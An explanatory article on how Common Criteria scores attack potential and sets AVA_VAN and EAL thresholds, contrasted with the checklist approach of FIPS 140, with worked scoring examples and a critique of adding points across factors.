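# Attack potential in Common Criteria and the security levels of FIPS 140

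## Two schemes for certifying that a product protects secrets

Common Criteria and FIPS 140 are the two main public schemes for certifying that a product protects secrets. In both, a private laboratory examines the product, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Common Criteria, in full the Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, is an international standard for nearly any kind of computer hardware or software, including operating systems, firewalls, printers and the chips in passports. FIPS 140, a United States Federal Information Processing Standard, applies only to cryptographic modules, which are the devices and programs that encrypt data, sign messages and hold the keys for doing so.

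The schemes exist because most buyers cannot judge such products themselves. Common Criteria (2022), the current edition of a standard published by governments, explains that many owners of valuable data lack the expertise or resources to decide whether a product's protections are good enough, and do not always want to take the developer's word for it. The weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that make it up, are now valuable data of this kind, since anyone who copies them can run the model. Some of the hardware that could guard them already has a certificate from one scheme or the other, so it matters how much a certificate reveals about how hard the weights are to steal.

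Passport chips are one kind of product certified under Common Criteria. The chip stores the holder's photograph and personal details, and usually a secret key that lets border equipment check that the chip is genuine. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a public database that held 6,995 certification records in September 2026, includes French certificates from May and June of that year for the software on such chips.

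The typical FIPS 140 product is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-protected device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. It may be a box in a data-centre rack or a card inside a server. For example, a bank's computer sends the HSM a payment message to sign, and the HSM returns only the signature. Common Criteria can also cover HSMs, so the two schemes overlap.

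### Who runs the schemes, who pays and who wants a certificate

Governments run Common Criteria jointly, through a recognition arrangement whose members accept one another's certificates. A developer who has a product certified in one member country can sell it in the others without a second evaluation. The arrangement had 36 member countries in August 2025, when Cyprus joined, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some members issue certificates (18 national schemes did so in March 2023), and the rest only recognise them.

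Each issuing country has a certification body, which the 2022 edition of the standard calls an evaluation authority. Canada's is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, whose *Common Criteria* page outlines the usual procedure. The developer hires an accredited evaluation laboratory to test the product. The certification body supervises the technical work and then publishes the result.

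The developer is therefore the laboratory's paying customer, which creates a conflict of interest. As a safeguard, the certification body should monitor all evaluations in progress and ensure that laboratories work impartially and apply the criteria correctly, under the terms that the founding members set out in Common Criteria (2000).

Demand for these certificates comes from purchasers, notably governments. The Cyber Centre recommends that network designers look first at the list of certified products, but warns that a certificate is not an endorsement and that they should also consider factors such as the vendor's reputation and the country of origin. The European Union has its own scheme built on Common Criteria, the EUCC, which covers chips, smartcards and other hardware and software. The *EUCC Certification Scheme* page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes it as voluntary.

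A national scheme can close when purchasers lose interest. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019, though it still recognises those issued elsewhere. Its National Cyber Security Centre cited limited demand from the British market and from developers, and argued that evaluating individual products was becoming less important to overall security.

US federal agencies must follow FIPS 140 when they use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information, including in modules that contractors operate on their behalf. The current version, FIPS 140-3, is *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Agencies may substitute a module approved for classified use. Private organisations may adopt the standard voluntarily.

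NIST and the Canadian Communications Security Establishment, the parent body of today's Cyber Centre, set up the validation programme in July 1995, according to NIST's *Application Package and Information*. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* reports that more than 1,000 modules now have an active validation. On the same page, NIST says agencies should treat data protected by unvalidated cryptography as plaintext, as if it were not encrypted, so validation is close to a requirement for vendors that want federal customers.

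Payment works much as it does in Common Criteria. The vendor chooses an accredited laboratory and pays its fee. NIST also charges a fee for reviewing the laboratory's report, according to its *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016). The laboratory has to pay this fee before the review can start, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. Presumably the vendor bears that cost too.

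### What a certificate covers

A Common Criteria certificate covers a target of evaluation, meaning the exact product, version and configuration that the laboratory examined. The target can be a complete product, part of one, or several products together. The governments behind Common Criteria insist that nobody should present the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole.

The French passport certificates show how narrow a target can be. Sec-certs lists separate certificates for two configurations of the same software, the CombICAO Applet v2.2. One covers its use as a device for making electronic signatures, and the other covers a configuration that uses the access-control protocols of travel documents. A certificate is as specific to a version as it is to a configuration. In July 2026 the Cyber Centre alerted users to a critical vulnerability in a certified line of Cisco routers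 and advised them to install a newer software release. It added that the newer release had no Common Criteria certificate, so users had to choose between the certified version and the repaired one.

The security target is the document that states what the product claims to protect, against which threats and under which assumptions. It separates the protections that the product provides, which Common Criteria evaluators examine, from those that its surroundings must provide. For a passport chip, the surroundings could include secure premises for generating the keys and loading them onto the chip. The evaluators assume that the surroundings are exactly as the security target describes them, so anyone who relies on the certificate has to find out separately whether that is true.

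A developer can write a security target from scratch or base it on a protection profile, which sets out security requirements for a class of products, such as network firewalls, rather than for one particular product. Groups of purchasers, developers, evaluators and academics write these profiles. Profiles help buyers because two firewalls whose developers followed the same profile are easier to compare than two whose developers each decided what to claim.

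Under FIPS 140, NIST and its Canadian partner validate a cryptographic module, which is the hardware, software or firmware inside a defined boundary. In an HSM, the boundary might follow the metal case of the whole unit or only the edge of one card inside the case. The boundary determines what the certificate covers, much as the target of evaluation does in Common Criteria, so validating a card inside a rack unit does not validate the rest of the unit.

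Zeroisation means that a device erases its secrets, either on command or when it detects tampering. It is one of the main reasons for putting keys in an HSM. An operator can wipe the device before sending it for repair, and a thief who cuts into a device with tamper detection should find the keys already erased.

### Where the schemes came from

A working group from government and industry developed the first version of the standard, FIPS 140-1, which appeared in 1994. It had to cover data ranging from routine administrative records to million-dollar transfers and information on which lives depend, and sites ranging from guarded facilities to completely unprotected locations. The group therefore defined four security levels, each stricter than the one below, across eleven areas of requirements. NIST released FIPS 140-2 on 25 May 2001, with changes that reflected newer technology and comments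 from vendors, laboratories and users. NIST reviewed the standard after five years, but no consensus on a successor emerged until the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had issued their 2012 revision of ISO/IEC 19790, which itself descends from earlier versions of FIPS 140. NIST based FIPS 140-3, published on 22 March 2019, on that international standard. According to NIST, the only major change was the addition of requirements on non-invasive attacks, in which an attacker reads secrets from signals such as power use or timing without opening the device. NIST stopped taking FIPS 140-2 submissions for new certificates, with some exceptions, after March 2022, and it scheduled the retirement of that version for 21 September 2026.

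Common Criteria was formed in the 1990s, when governments combined their existing American, European and Canadian criteria. The US Department of Defense had rated computer systems in the 1980s under its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had agreed on European criteria at the start of the 1990s, and Canada had written its own. The combined criteria also became an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. In May 2000 agencies from 13 countries entered into the recognition arrangement, partly to "eliminate the burden of duplicating evaluations" (Common Criteria, 2000). They were cautious about trusting one another, so they limited recognition to the first four of the seven evaluation assurance levels (EAL), which fix how deeply a laboratory examines a product. For years the member nations wrote the text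 and ISO and IEC then published it, but the current edition, CC:2022, began as an ISO/IEC standard. It appeared in November 2022 and was the first major revision since 2017. The changeover has been gradual. Canada has required the new edition for some products since July 2024, but still lets developers use the old one where the relevant protection profile has not been updated.

### Measuring effort and checking a list

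The schemes differ most in what the laboratory tries to learn. In a traditional Common Criteria evaluation, the evaluator looks for ways to break the product and estimates how much effort the best one would take. The standard calls this effort attack potential, and evaluators score it in points for factors such as time, expertise and equipment. To pass, the product must withstand the level of effort the developer has committed to, which is set in advance by the grade of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN).

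A FIPS 140 tester starts from a public list of requirements, so the vendor knows before the test what the laboratory will look for. The tester checks, for instance, whether an HSM has the physical protections required at its claimed level, whether it erases keys when it should, and whether its self-tests work.

If a laboratory finds that a skilled engineer with a well-equipped workshop could read a key out of a device in three weeks, that finding is the most important result of a traditional Common Criteria evaluation and may decide the verdict. FIPS 140 has no general provision for considering such a finding. A module meets the standard if it has every listed protection in working order, and its FIPS level can't be converted into the time an attacker would need.

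NIST warns that conformance to the standard is not enough to ensure that a particular module is secure. It describes the primary goal of a secure system as making any attack take more effort than the possible gain is worth to the attacker, and it leaves the owner of the data to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The list still has advantages. Two competent laboratories ought to reach the same result from it. That is harder to guarantee for an estimate of effort, because the estimate depends on how inventive the evaluators were and what attacks were known at the time. The founders of the recognition arrangement acknowledged that applying the criteria would often require expert professional judgement.

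Common Criteria now allows both methods. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), a technical report on the changes in the new edition, calls them the attack-based and the specification-based approach. In the attack-based approach, an evaluator forms hypotheses about possible flaws from the product's documents, earlier tests and academic research, and then designs tests to see whether those flaws are real. The developer cannot foresee all of these tests. In the specification-based approach, a protection profile fixes the tests beforehand and the evaluator runs only those, which is much closer to the method of FIPS 140. ISO/IEC's experts accept the drawback that newly relevant attacks go untested if the profile's writers did not think of them.

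A Common Criteria certificate is therefore not always based on an estimate of the effort an attack would take. Buyers who want to know how hard a product is to attack have to read the security target and certification report to see which approach the laboratory used.

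## How Common Criteria scores an attack

Evaluators calculate attack potential by scoring five factors on separate scales and adding up the points. The factors are time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment. The method comes from an annex to the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluators' handbook that accompanies the standard. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board (CCMB) maintains both documents.

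Evaluators use this annex to calculate scores unless their certification body prescribes something else, as happens for smartcard chips and secure hardware boxes. Common Criteria requires evaluations to use the latest errata, currently version 1.2 of CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025). The entries on this annex correct only cross-references and leave its numbers unchanged. DSC iTC (2026), a technical community that maintains a protection profile, still treated version 1.2 as the latest at the end of May 2026.

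### From a suspected flaw to a score

CCMB suggests five kinds of attack to look for: bypassing a protection, tampering with the product, attacking a mechanism directly (such as by guessing passwords), monitoring the product for leaks, and exploiting misleading instructions or bad settings. The evaluator works out a provisional score on paper for each attack that seems possible in the product's intended surroundings. If a penetration test is needed to find out whether the attack works, the evaluator then runs one, and only successful attacks count against the product.

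Evaluators can skip calculating a score when an attack is clearly within or clearly beyond the reach of the attacker they are considering. They also don't score attacks that rely on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm. Other parts of the evaluation check that the product implements its cipher correctly, but the score doesn't reflect whether the cipher itself is sound.

### The five factors

Elapsed time is the total time an attacker needs to find a possible flaw, develop a method and carry out the attack. Under CCMB, evaluators must assume the worst case, which presumably means the shortest credible time. An attack that takes up to a day scores 0 points, and one that takes a month scores 4. Each further month adds 3 points up to the fourth month and 2 points after that. Anything over six months scores 19, the maximum.

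Expertise means general skill, not knowledge of the particular product. A layman has none. A proficient person is familiar with how this type of product behaves. An expert knows the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and the techniques for devising new attacks. The top level, multiple experts, applies only when separate stages of the attack need expert skill in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Several proficient people working together still count as proficient.

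Knowledge of the product depends on how closely the developer guards the information that the attack requires:

- Public information is available to anyone, for instance on the internet.
- Restricted information leaves the developer only under a non-disclosure agreement.
- Sensitive information circulates only among particular teams inside the developer.
- Critical information is known to a few individuals, each with a strict need for it.

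If an attack requires several kinds of information, only the most closely guarded kind counts. Evaluators would rate the source code of an open-source design as public or at most restricted, and that of a closely held design as sensitive or critical.

Window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many units the attack uses up, since physical attacks often destroy the device. Access scores zero points if it carries no risk of detection and the attacker can get as many units as they want. It is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten units, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred units, and difficult beyond either of those limits. A rating of "none" has no point value because it means the attack is impossible in the product's intended surroundings, as when a key changes every week but the attack takes two weeks.

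Equipment is standard if anyone can readily get it, like a debugger or a script from the internet. It is specialised if the attacker can get it with some effort, for example by buying power analysis tools or linking hundreds of PCs. Bespoke equipment has to be made specially, has controlled distribution, or is very expensive. If separate stages of an attack need clearly different test benches of specialised equipment, evaluators rate the whole set as bespoke.

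| Factor | Steps, with points in brackets |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day (0), a week (1), a fortnight (2), a month (4), 2 months (7), 3 months (10), 4 months (13), 5 months (15), 6 months (17), any longer (19) |
| Expertise | layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the product | public (0), restricted (3), sensitive (7), critical (11) |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited access (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10), none (attack not possible) |
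| Equipment | standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

Evaluators may choose a value between two steps. An attack that uses up twenty units sits near the bottom of the moderate range, so it can score something between 1 and 4 for access. The sum then falls into a band:

| Sum of points | Attack potential |
|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate |
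| 20 to 24 | High |
| 25 or more | Beyond High |

Motivation has no row in the table, although CCMB defines attack potential in terms of expertise, resources and motivation. It is left out because it is hard to turn into a probability of attack and because the value of an asset is subjective. Motivation matters earlier, when a developer considers who might want the asset and chooses how strong an attacker the product should withstand.

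### What counts towards the sum

An attack counts as complete only if it reaches something the product protects. If an experiment on a chip reveals a few bytes of a secret key, the evaluator has to consider how an attacker would get the rest, perhaps by more measurements or by trying every remaining possibility, and include that work in the score. The evaluator does not always have to carry out the whole attack. Evaluators often estimate the later stages and record their reasoning in the evaluation report.

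If several complete attacks work, the one with the lowest score determines the result, because one successful attack below the required level is enough to fail the product. The same applies to different versions of one attack. CCMB notes that the factors can often replace one another, as when expertise or equipment saves time, and tells evaluators to use the combination with the lower score.

Time can replace knowledge in the same way, since an attacker without the design documents may be able to reconstruct them by taking the product apart. If an expert with sensitive documents could break a product in a week, using ordinary equipment and unlimited access, the attack scores 1 for time, 6 for expertise and 7 for knowledge, a total of 14, which is Moderate. If the same expert could also do it in two months from public information, that attack scores 7 for time and 6 for expertise, a total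 of 13, which is Enhanced-Basic. The product's score is the lower total, 13.

The sum covers both finding the flaw and using it. According to JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, European guidance for one class of product, the general method has not separated the two phases since version 3.1 of Common Criteria. If a flaw takes five months to find and an afternoon to use, the attack scores 15 for time, and the total doesn't reflect how easy it is to repeat. Yet CCMB also assumes that identifying a flaw produces a step-by-step script for attacking another unit. Anyone who gets that script needs much less effort than the score indicates.

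### Two attacks, scored

In the first example, a proficient person spends a month attacking a product with public information and ordinary equipment. The month scores 4 and the proficiency scores 3. Knowledge and equipment score 0, and so does access if the attacker has bought the product and can work on it at home undisturbed. The total is then 7, which is in the Basic range.

In the second example, an expert needs three months, restricted documents and specialised equipment. The attack scores 10 points for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge and 4 for equipment. Access is again unlimited and adds no points, so the total is 23, which is High.

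The table below shows how much each factor can change these totals when it goes from its lowest value to its highest and the other four stay fixed.

| Factor changed | First attack (7, Basic) | Second attack (23, High) |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 to 22, Basic to High | 13 to 32, Enhanced-Basic to Beyond High |
| Expertise | 4 to 12, Basic to Enhanced-Basic | 17 to 25, Moderate to Beyond High |
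| Knowledge of the product | 7 to 18, Basic to Moderate | 20 to 31, High to Beyond High |
| Window of opportunity | 7 to 17, Basic to Moderate | 23 to 33, High to Beyond High |
| Equipment | 7 to 16, Basic to Moderate | 19 to 28, Moderate to Beyond High |

Time changes the band most in both cases, and it is the only factor that can raise the first attack from Basic to High or lower the second to Enhanced-Basic. This comparison is only arithmetic, and some of the combinations could hardly occur in practice. For example, a layman with a power-analysis bench would make little progress in three months.

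Lowering a single factor of the second attack by one step changes the band only if that factor is equipment. Without the need for specialised tools, the total is 19, which is Moderate. One step less of time, expertise or knowledge gives a total of 20, which is still High. The point gaps between steps differ, so the effect of a small change depends on where the attack already sits on the scale.

Elapsed time has so much weight that an attack can reach the top band with few points from the other factors. A single expert who spends seven months on a product, with public information, a laptop and unlimited access, scores 19 for time and 6 for expertise. The total of 25 is rated Beyond High, yet the attack costs about seven months of one person's salary, which many organisations could afford.

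The table also has no row for the number of attackers. Read literally, it gives ten experts in the same field who finish the same job in a month 4 points for time and 6 for expertise, a total of 10, which is Enhanced-Basic. An evaluator who strictly applied the rule that the lowest-scoring path counts would have to ask whether the work could be divided that way.

### CCMB's own example

CCMB works through one calculation in full, for a system protected by a pass number. The number must have four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no consecutive runs such as 4567. In the worst case the user chooses only four digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers with no repeated digits, and removing the 14 rising and falling runs leaves 5,026.

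The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong attempt, but its counter resets after five minutes. An attacker can therefore try five numbers every five minutes without triggering the lock. The search needs 2,513 attempts on average, which takes about 42 hours at 60 attempts an hour.

CCMB concludes that a layman with easy access and standard equipment could do this within days, gives the attack a total of 1, and rates it below Basic. Neither the total nor the rating matches CCMB's own table. Two days of work score 1 and easy access scores another 1, for a total of 2. The Basic band starts at 0, so either total would be Basic. The errata do not correct the example. The pass number is weak under either total, but if CCMB can misapply its own table in a simple case, laboratories can presumably do so in harder ones.

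### A laboratory's score for a real test

Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025), in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, describe a more complicated case from the evaluation laboratory they run at Poland's National Institute of Telecommunications. The product was a software component that authorises electronic signatures made on a remote server. The testers built a fake requester that put messages into the system's internal queue, to try to make the cryptographic module sign a request that nobody had authenticated.

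The laboratory needed to show that this test was demanding enough for the highest grade of vulnerability analysis. It used a French variant of the general table that is intended for software and has some different values. The test scored 7 for more than a month's work, 8 for multiple experts, 11 for critical knowledge, 1 for easy access and 2 for specialised software. The total was 29, above the threshold of 25.

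More than a third of that total comes from the testers' knowledge of the source code, which they had reviewed and rated as critical information. Their calculation covers only this route, but an attacker without the code might spend longer on the product instead. With the general table's values for time, an attacker who succeeded in four months using public information would score 13 + 8 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 24, just below the threshold. The published score does not show whether anyone could do this.

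As a check, Andrukiewicz and Krawiec also rated the attack under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to grade the severity of software flaws. They rated its attack complexity as "high" and concluded that their method was correct and verifiable. This is weak support, because attack complexity in that system has only two values, low and high, and the same laboratory made both ratings.

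### Is it meaningful to add the points?

Each scale in the table is a ranking. An expert has more skill than a proficient person, and restricted information is harder to get than public information. Nothing in the definitions suggests that these two differences are the same size, but each is worth 3 points, as is the difference between two months' work and three. The evaluator adds the points together, so these three differences are interchangeable in the total.

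As a result, very different attacks can have the same score. A layman who works for seven months with public information and ordinary equipment scores 19, which is Moderate. So does an expert who breaks the product in a week with easy access and critical design information (1 + 6 + 11 + 1). But the 11 points for critical information reflect the difficulty of obtaining it, and an employee of the developer who already has it doesn't face that difficulty. Without those points the second attack scores 8, which is Basic, so an owner who worries about the developer's own staff should see the two attacks very differently.

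A single total also doesn't show how uncertain its parts are. In the second worked example, if the evaluator cannot tell whether the attack would take three months or four, the total is either 23 (High) or 26 (Beyond High). The middle bands are narrow: Enhanced-Basic spans four values, Moderate six and High five. A one-step error in a single factor therefore often changes the band.

Engineers who assess risks to cars have the same problem with a similar table. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) reports that the state of expert knowledge can shift the points for time and expertise by up to 16, and the assumed attacker profile can shift the points for access by up to 10. Three of the rating bands on the automotive scale are only 14, 6 and 5 points wide. These shifts come from different assumptions about the attack, so they don't measure how far two careful assessors would disagree. The automotive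 scale is also coarser, jumping from 4 points for a month to 17 for six months. Even so, a rating is hard to interpret unless the assessor states the assumptions behind it.

Adding points is particularly doubtful when an attack chains several flaws together. CCMB warns that weaknesses which look hard to exploit individually may deserve a lower rating in combination, because one can make another easier to use, but it gives no formula for this. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) discusses a real attack that used four separate vulnerabilities to break into the trusted execution environment of Qualcomm chips, a protected area of the processor meant to keep code and data secret from the rest of the machine. Under the smartcard version of the table, each vulnerability scored only 6 to 8 points for the work of finding it. O'Donoghue, who chairs the group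 on attacks at GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body for secure devices, lists multi-part attacks among the things that this version does not really consider.

### The table as a convention

Defenders of the table usually describe it as a convention rather than a measurement. CCMB states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies, and it says the method is meant to remove some of the subjectivity from evaluators' judgement. On this view, giving 3 points for an expert's extra skill can be useful without being exactly true, so long as every laboratory does it. When laboratories that share a table disagree, they at least disagree about something specific, such as whether a document was restricted or sensitive.

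CCMB lets an evaluator depart from the calculated rating with a justification, for instance when an attack depends on an unlikely stroke of luck, which the points don't account for. A security target can also describe the assumed attackers factor by factor, for example as experts with specialised equipment, instead of using a single band. This partly answers the complaint about hidden differences, because a reader can see what kind of attacker the developer had in mind.

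The defence works only if somebody updates the convention in light of experience, which does happen for secure hardware. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) describes a consortium of vendors, certification bodies and laboratories that maintains the rating procedure. ENISA (2025) has published a version for secure hardware boxes that laboratories must follow under the EU scheme, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) is the counterpart for chips. Both documents draw on past evaluations and industry input.

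Attack scoring is less well established for software. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec found no commonly recognised catalogue of attacks when they evaluated their signing product, and they call agreement on a shared set of values "non-trivial". According to O'Donoghue, so few accepted methods exist that evaluators apply the smartcard version where it was never meant to be used. His group wants to write ratings suited to software, and one of its stated goals is to make assessments comparable.

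Outside certification, people adapt the table more freely. *Experimental vulnerability analysis of QKD based on attack ratings* (2020) applies it to quantum key distribution, a way of using quantum physics to share encryption keys, and leaves out elapsed time. Scores from that version can rank attacks on the same kind of equipment, but they cannot be compared with Common Criteria totals.

A certification body could test whether the table makes laboratories agree by giving several of them the same description of an attack, having each score it independently, and comparing the totals. There seems to be no published study of this kind. Until there is one, the case for the general table rests on its authors' experience and on the certification bodies that supervise its use. A difference of two or three points between products from different laboratories is probably too small to matter much to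 a buyer, even when it puts them in different bands.

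## How a score decides whether a product passes

A product passes its vulnerability analysis if every attack that works scores at or above a threshold. The developer determines the threshold before testing begins by choosing one of the five grades of AVA_VAN, the Common Criteria requirement for vulnerability analysis. A product with a given flaw can therefore pass at one grade and fail at the next.

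### From the public search to the verdict

Suppose a developer submits an HSM that sits on a company network and commits it to AVA_VAN.3. The evaluators first check that the test unit matches the configuration in the security target, as CCMB requires. If they can't tell what state the unit is in, they install it themselves, using only the instructions that customers get.

Next, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses, including mailing lists, security forums and research papers. At the two lowest grades they concentrate on sources about the product itself. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards they also look for weaknesses in the technologies used in it. CCMB reasons that published flaws and ready-made attack tools raise the attack potential of anyone who finds them, so an evaluator should find them too.

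The 2022 edition requires developers to list third-party components from AVA_VAN.2 upwards. The evaluators' handbook originally had no step that used the list, but CCMB added one in its errata, so evaluators must now search for weaknesses in the listed components and in any outside products on which the target of evaluation depends. In the example, the list includes a software library for reading network messages, and the search finds a report that this library mishandles malformed messages.

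The evaluators then study the design, using the developer's specification of the product's interfaces, description of its internal structure, and account of how it protects itself against interference. They look for possible errors in that account and write down hypotheses about flaws. CCMB suggests starting points, such as malformed input at an external interface, or a buffer overflow (data written past the end of its allotted memory) that weakens the separation between processes. For the HSM, the hypothesis is that a malformed message could trigger commands that should require an operator's login.

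Evaluators settle the matter with a penetration test. They write down the set-up, steps and expected result in enough detail for a colleague elsewhere to repeat the test. They may improvise further tests when something unexpected happens, and may replace a long test with a calculation if a short trial shows that repeated attempts are likely to succeed. When a test disproves a hypothesis, they have to work out whether their own analysis or the developer's documents were wrong. Errors in the documents matter because other parts of the evaluation rely on those documents.

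Suppose the test succeeds and the attack takes an expert two weeks, using restricted documents, ordinary equipment and less than a day's access to the HSM. It scores 2 for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 0 for equipment and 1 for access. The total of 12 is in the Enhanced-Basic range. AVA_VAN.3 requires a product to resist attackers at that level, so the HSM fails. The developer can repair the flaw and have the product tested again.

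### The five grades

For each grade, the table gives the assumed attacker and the lowest score a working attack can have without failing the product. The scores follow from the bands of the general table; smartcards and secure hardware boxes have their own scales. The last column lists the Common Criteria evaluation assurance levels (EAL) that include each grade.

| Grade | What the evaluators study | Attack potential to resist | Lowest score that passes | Included in |
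|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | public sources, manuals, security target | Basic | 10 | EAL1 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | also the interface specification, design and security architecture | Basic | 10 | EAL2, EAL3 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | also a selection of the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-Basic | 14 | EAL4 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | the whole implementation, by a method fixed in advance | Moderate | 20 | EAL5 |
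| AVA_VAN.5 | as for AVA_VAN.4 | High | 25 | EAL6, EAL7 |

AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 have the same threshold but differ in how thoroughly evaluators search for vulnerabilities. At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators rely on a search of public sources, so they could miss a flaw that anyone reading the design would notice.

At AVA_VAN.3 the evaluators may examine a sample of the developer's evidence if they justify their choice. The sample can depend on what an attacker could obtain. If the source code is public, the evaluators should consider it, and if the developer guards it closely, they may consult it only to follow up a particular concern. AVA_VAN.4 does not allow sampling, so the evaluators plan a search through all the evidence and should agree on the method with the certification body. CCMB copied the steps for AVA_VAN.5 from AVA_VAN.4 as far as possible, so the main difference is that the attacker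 has High attack potential.

AVA_VAN.5 is the highest grade, and even there an attack that scores 25, such as seven months' work by one expert with a laptop, does not fail a product. A product that only such an attack can break gets the same verdict as one that would take an intelligence agency years to break.

### Flaws that do not fail the product

If the developer of the HSM had chosen AVA_VAN.2, the HSM would have passed despite the same attack, because 12 points is more than a Basic attacker can manage. The evaluators would report the flaw as a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that only an attacker with more than the tested attack potential could use. They would have to describe the flaw, say how they learned of it, name the security requirement it breaks, and give the points for each of the five factors.

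CCMB asks evaluators to test up to the attack potential of the grade. It does not expect them to look for flaws that are harder to exploit, but it asks them to report any they happen to discover through their own expertise. The number of residual vulnerabilities in a report therefore depends partly on how curious and skilled the laboratory's staff were, so a report that lists none is weak evidence that none exist.

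Evaluators may list a suspected flaw as residual without testing it if their analysis indicates that only a stronger attacker than the evaluation covers could use it. If they overlook an easier way to exploit it, the product passes with a flaw that should have failed it. This risk is greatest when the flaw's score is close to the threshold, where an error of a point or two is enough to change the result.

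Buyers may never hear of these flaws. The laboratory writes up its detailed findings in the evaluation technical report for the certification body, and the public normally sees a shorter certification report. A buyer who faces stronger attackers than the grade assumes has good reason to ask the developer about residual vulnerabilities.

### Attacks that the surroundings rule out

Before testing, evaluators also rule out attacks that the product's intended environment would prevent. CCMB gives physical access as an example. If only authorised users can reach the product, an attacker may be unable to exploit a weakness to tampering. The evaluators record why they excluded the attack, and they neither test nor score it.

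Assumptions about where a product will be used can change whether it passes. For example, an HSM might have a case so thin that a proficient person could drill through it and reach the keys within a day, using ordinary tools. That attack scores 3 for expertise and 1 for easy access, a total of 4, so the HSM fails at every grade. If the security target places the HSM in a guarded room that only authorised staff can enter, the evaluators may exclude the attack, and the same device can pass. They can do this at every grade, so even a certificate at AVA_VAN.5 may provide no assurance against physical attacks.

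Authorised staff can still reach the device. CCMB notes that security targets differ in how far they trust administrators but typically assume that administrators always follow the rules. Under that assumption, the evaluation does not cover a technician who attacks the device with a drill inside the guarded room. An owner who worries about insiders has to check what the security target assumes about them.

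Developers have an incentive to assume favourable surroundings, because each assumption can remove attacks that the product would otherwise have to withstand. Some assumptions are hard to meet in practice. For example, according to the encyclopedia article *IEC 15408*, certified versions of Microsoft Windows were evaluated under conditions that may be unrealistic for ordinary use.

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces this gap to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense by a task force under Willis Ware. Ware wanted three kinds of certification: one for the design, one for each installation, and periodic recertification. The installation check would have covered the equipment on site and the procedures and administration of the organisation running it. The paper classes both Common Criteria and FIPS 140 as design certification only.

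Other rules can fill the gap. The European Union's rules for digital identity wallets, as reproduced on the legal monitoring site Lexaris, require wallet providers to state their assumptions about users' devices and confirm that those assumptions hold in practice.

### Why a higher EAL is not a stronger product

An EAL, the figure that vendors and buyers quote most often, is a package of requirements. Most of them concern how much evidence the developer supplies and how closely the laboratory examines it, so an EAL is not a measure of strength. The descriptions here follow the 2022 text, but ISO/IEC published a second edition of the part that defines the packages in April 2026.

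At EAL1 the laboratory can work from the product and its manuals, without the developer's help. At EAL2 the developer hands over design information and test results. EAL3 adds more complete testing, as well as controls over the place where the developer builds the product. At EAL4 the developer also supplies the implementation, such as the source code. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level that is likely to be economical for an existing product line, which may be why so many commercial products stop there.

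The upper levels require more exact design methods. EAL5 requires a better-structured product and semi-formal design descriptions, which use a restricted notation instead of free prose. EAL6 adds a formal mathematical model of selected security policies. EAL7 also requires formal specifications to support the design, which in practice limits it to products with a few tightly focused security functions.

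The expected attacker generally gets stronger as the EAL rises, but EAL and resistance are only loosely related. EAL2 and EAL3 both contain AVA_VAN.2, and EAL6 and EAL7 both contain AVA_VAN.5. A developer who moves from EAL6 to EAL7 must provide much more proof, but the product is still tested against an attacker of the same strength.

Developers can also raise a single requirement without changing the rest, which Common Criteria calls augmentation. They have to justify the addition, and they cannot drop anything from a package. EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 is a common combination, and it makes sense because EAL4 already requires every kind of document that the AVA_VAN.5 analysis needs, including the design, the implementation and the results of the developer's tests.

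A product certified at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 has to withstand stronger attacks than one certified at plain EAL5, which contains AVA_VAN.4. For example, if an expert's three-month attack scores 23, the product fails at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 but passes at EAL5, where the attack counts as a residual vulnerability.

EAL5's stricter design rules may prevent flaws that penetration testing would miss, since evaluators can only test for attacks they think of. A buyer who mainly fears a determined attacker would probably still prefer the higher AVA_VAN grade. The European wallet rules likewise require EAL4 together with an analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5 for the hardware that protects a wallet's keys.

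Vendors often shorten such combinations to "EAL4+". The plus sign shows only that the developer added something. It could be AVA_VAN.5 or a procedure for handling reported flaws, which is also a common addition but doesn't affect the threshold.

### Europe's two levels and recognition abroad

The EU's scheme, the EUCC, defines its levels by AVA_VAN, not EAL. Under the regulation of the European Commission (2025), a certificate at the level "substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, and one at the level "high" covers AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5.

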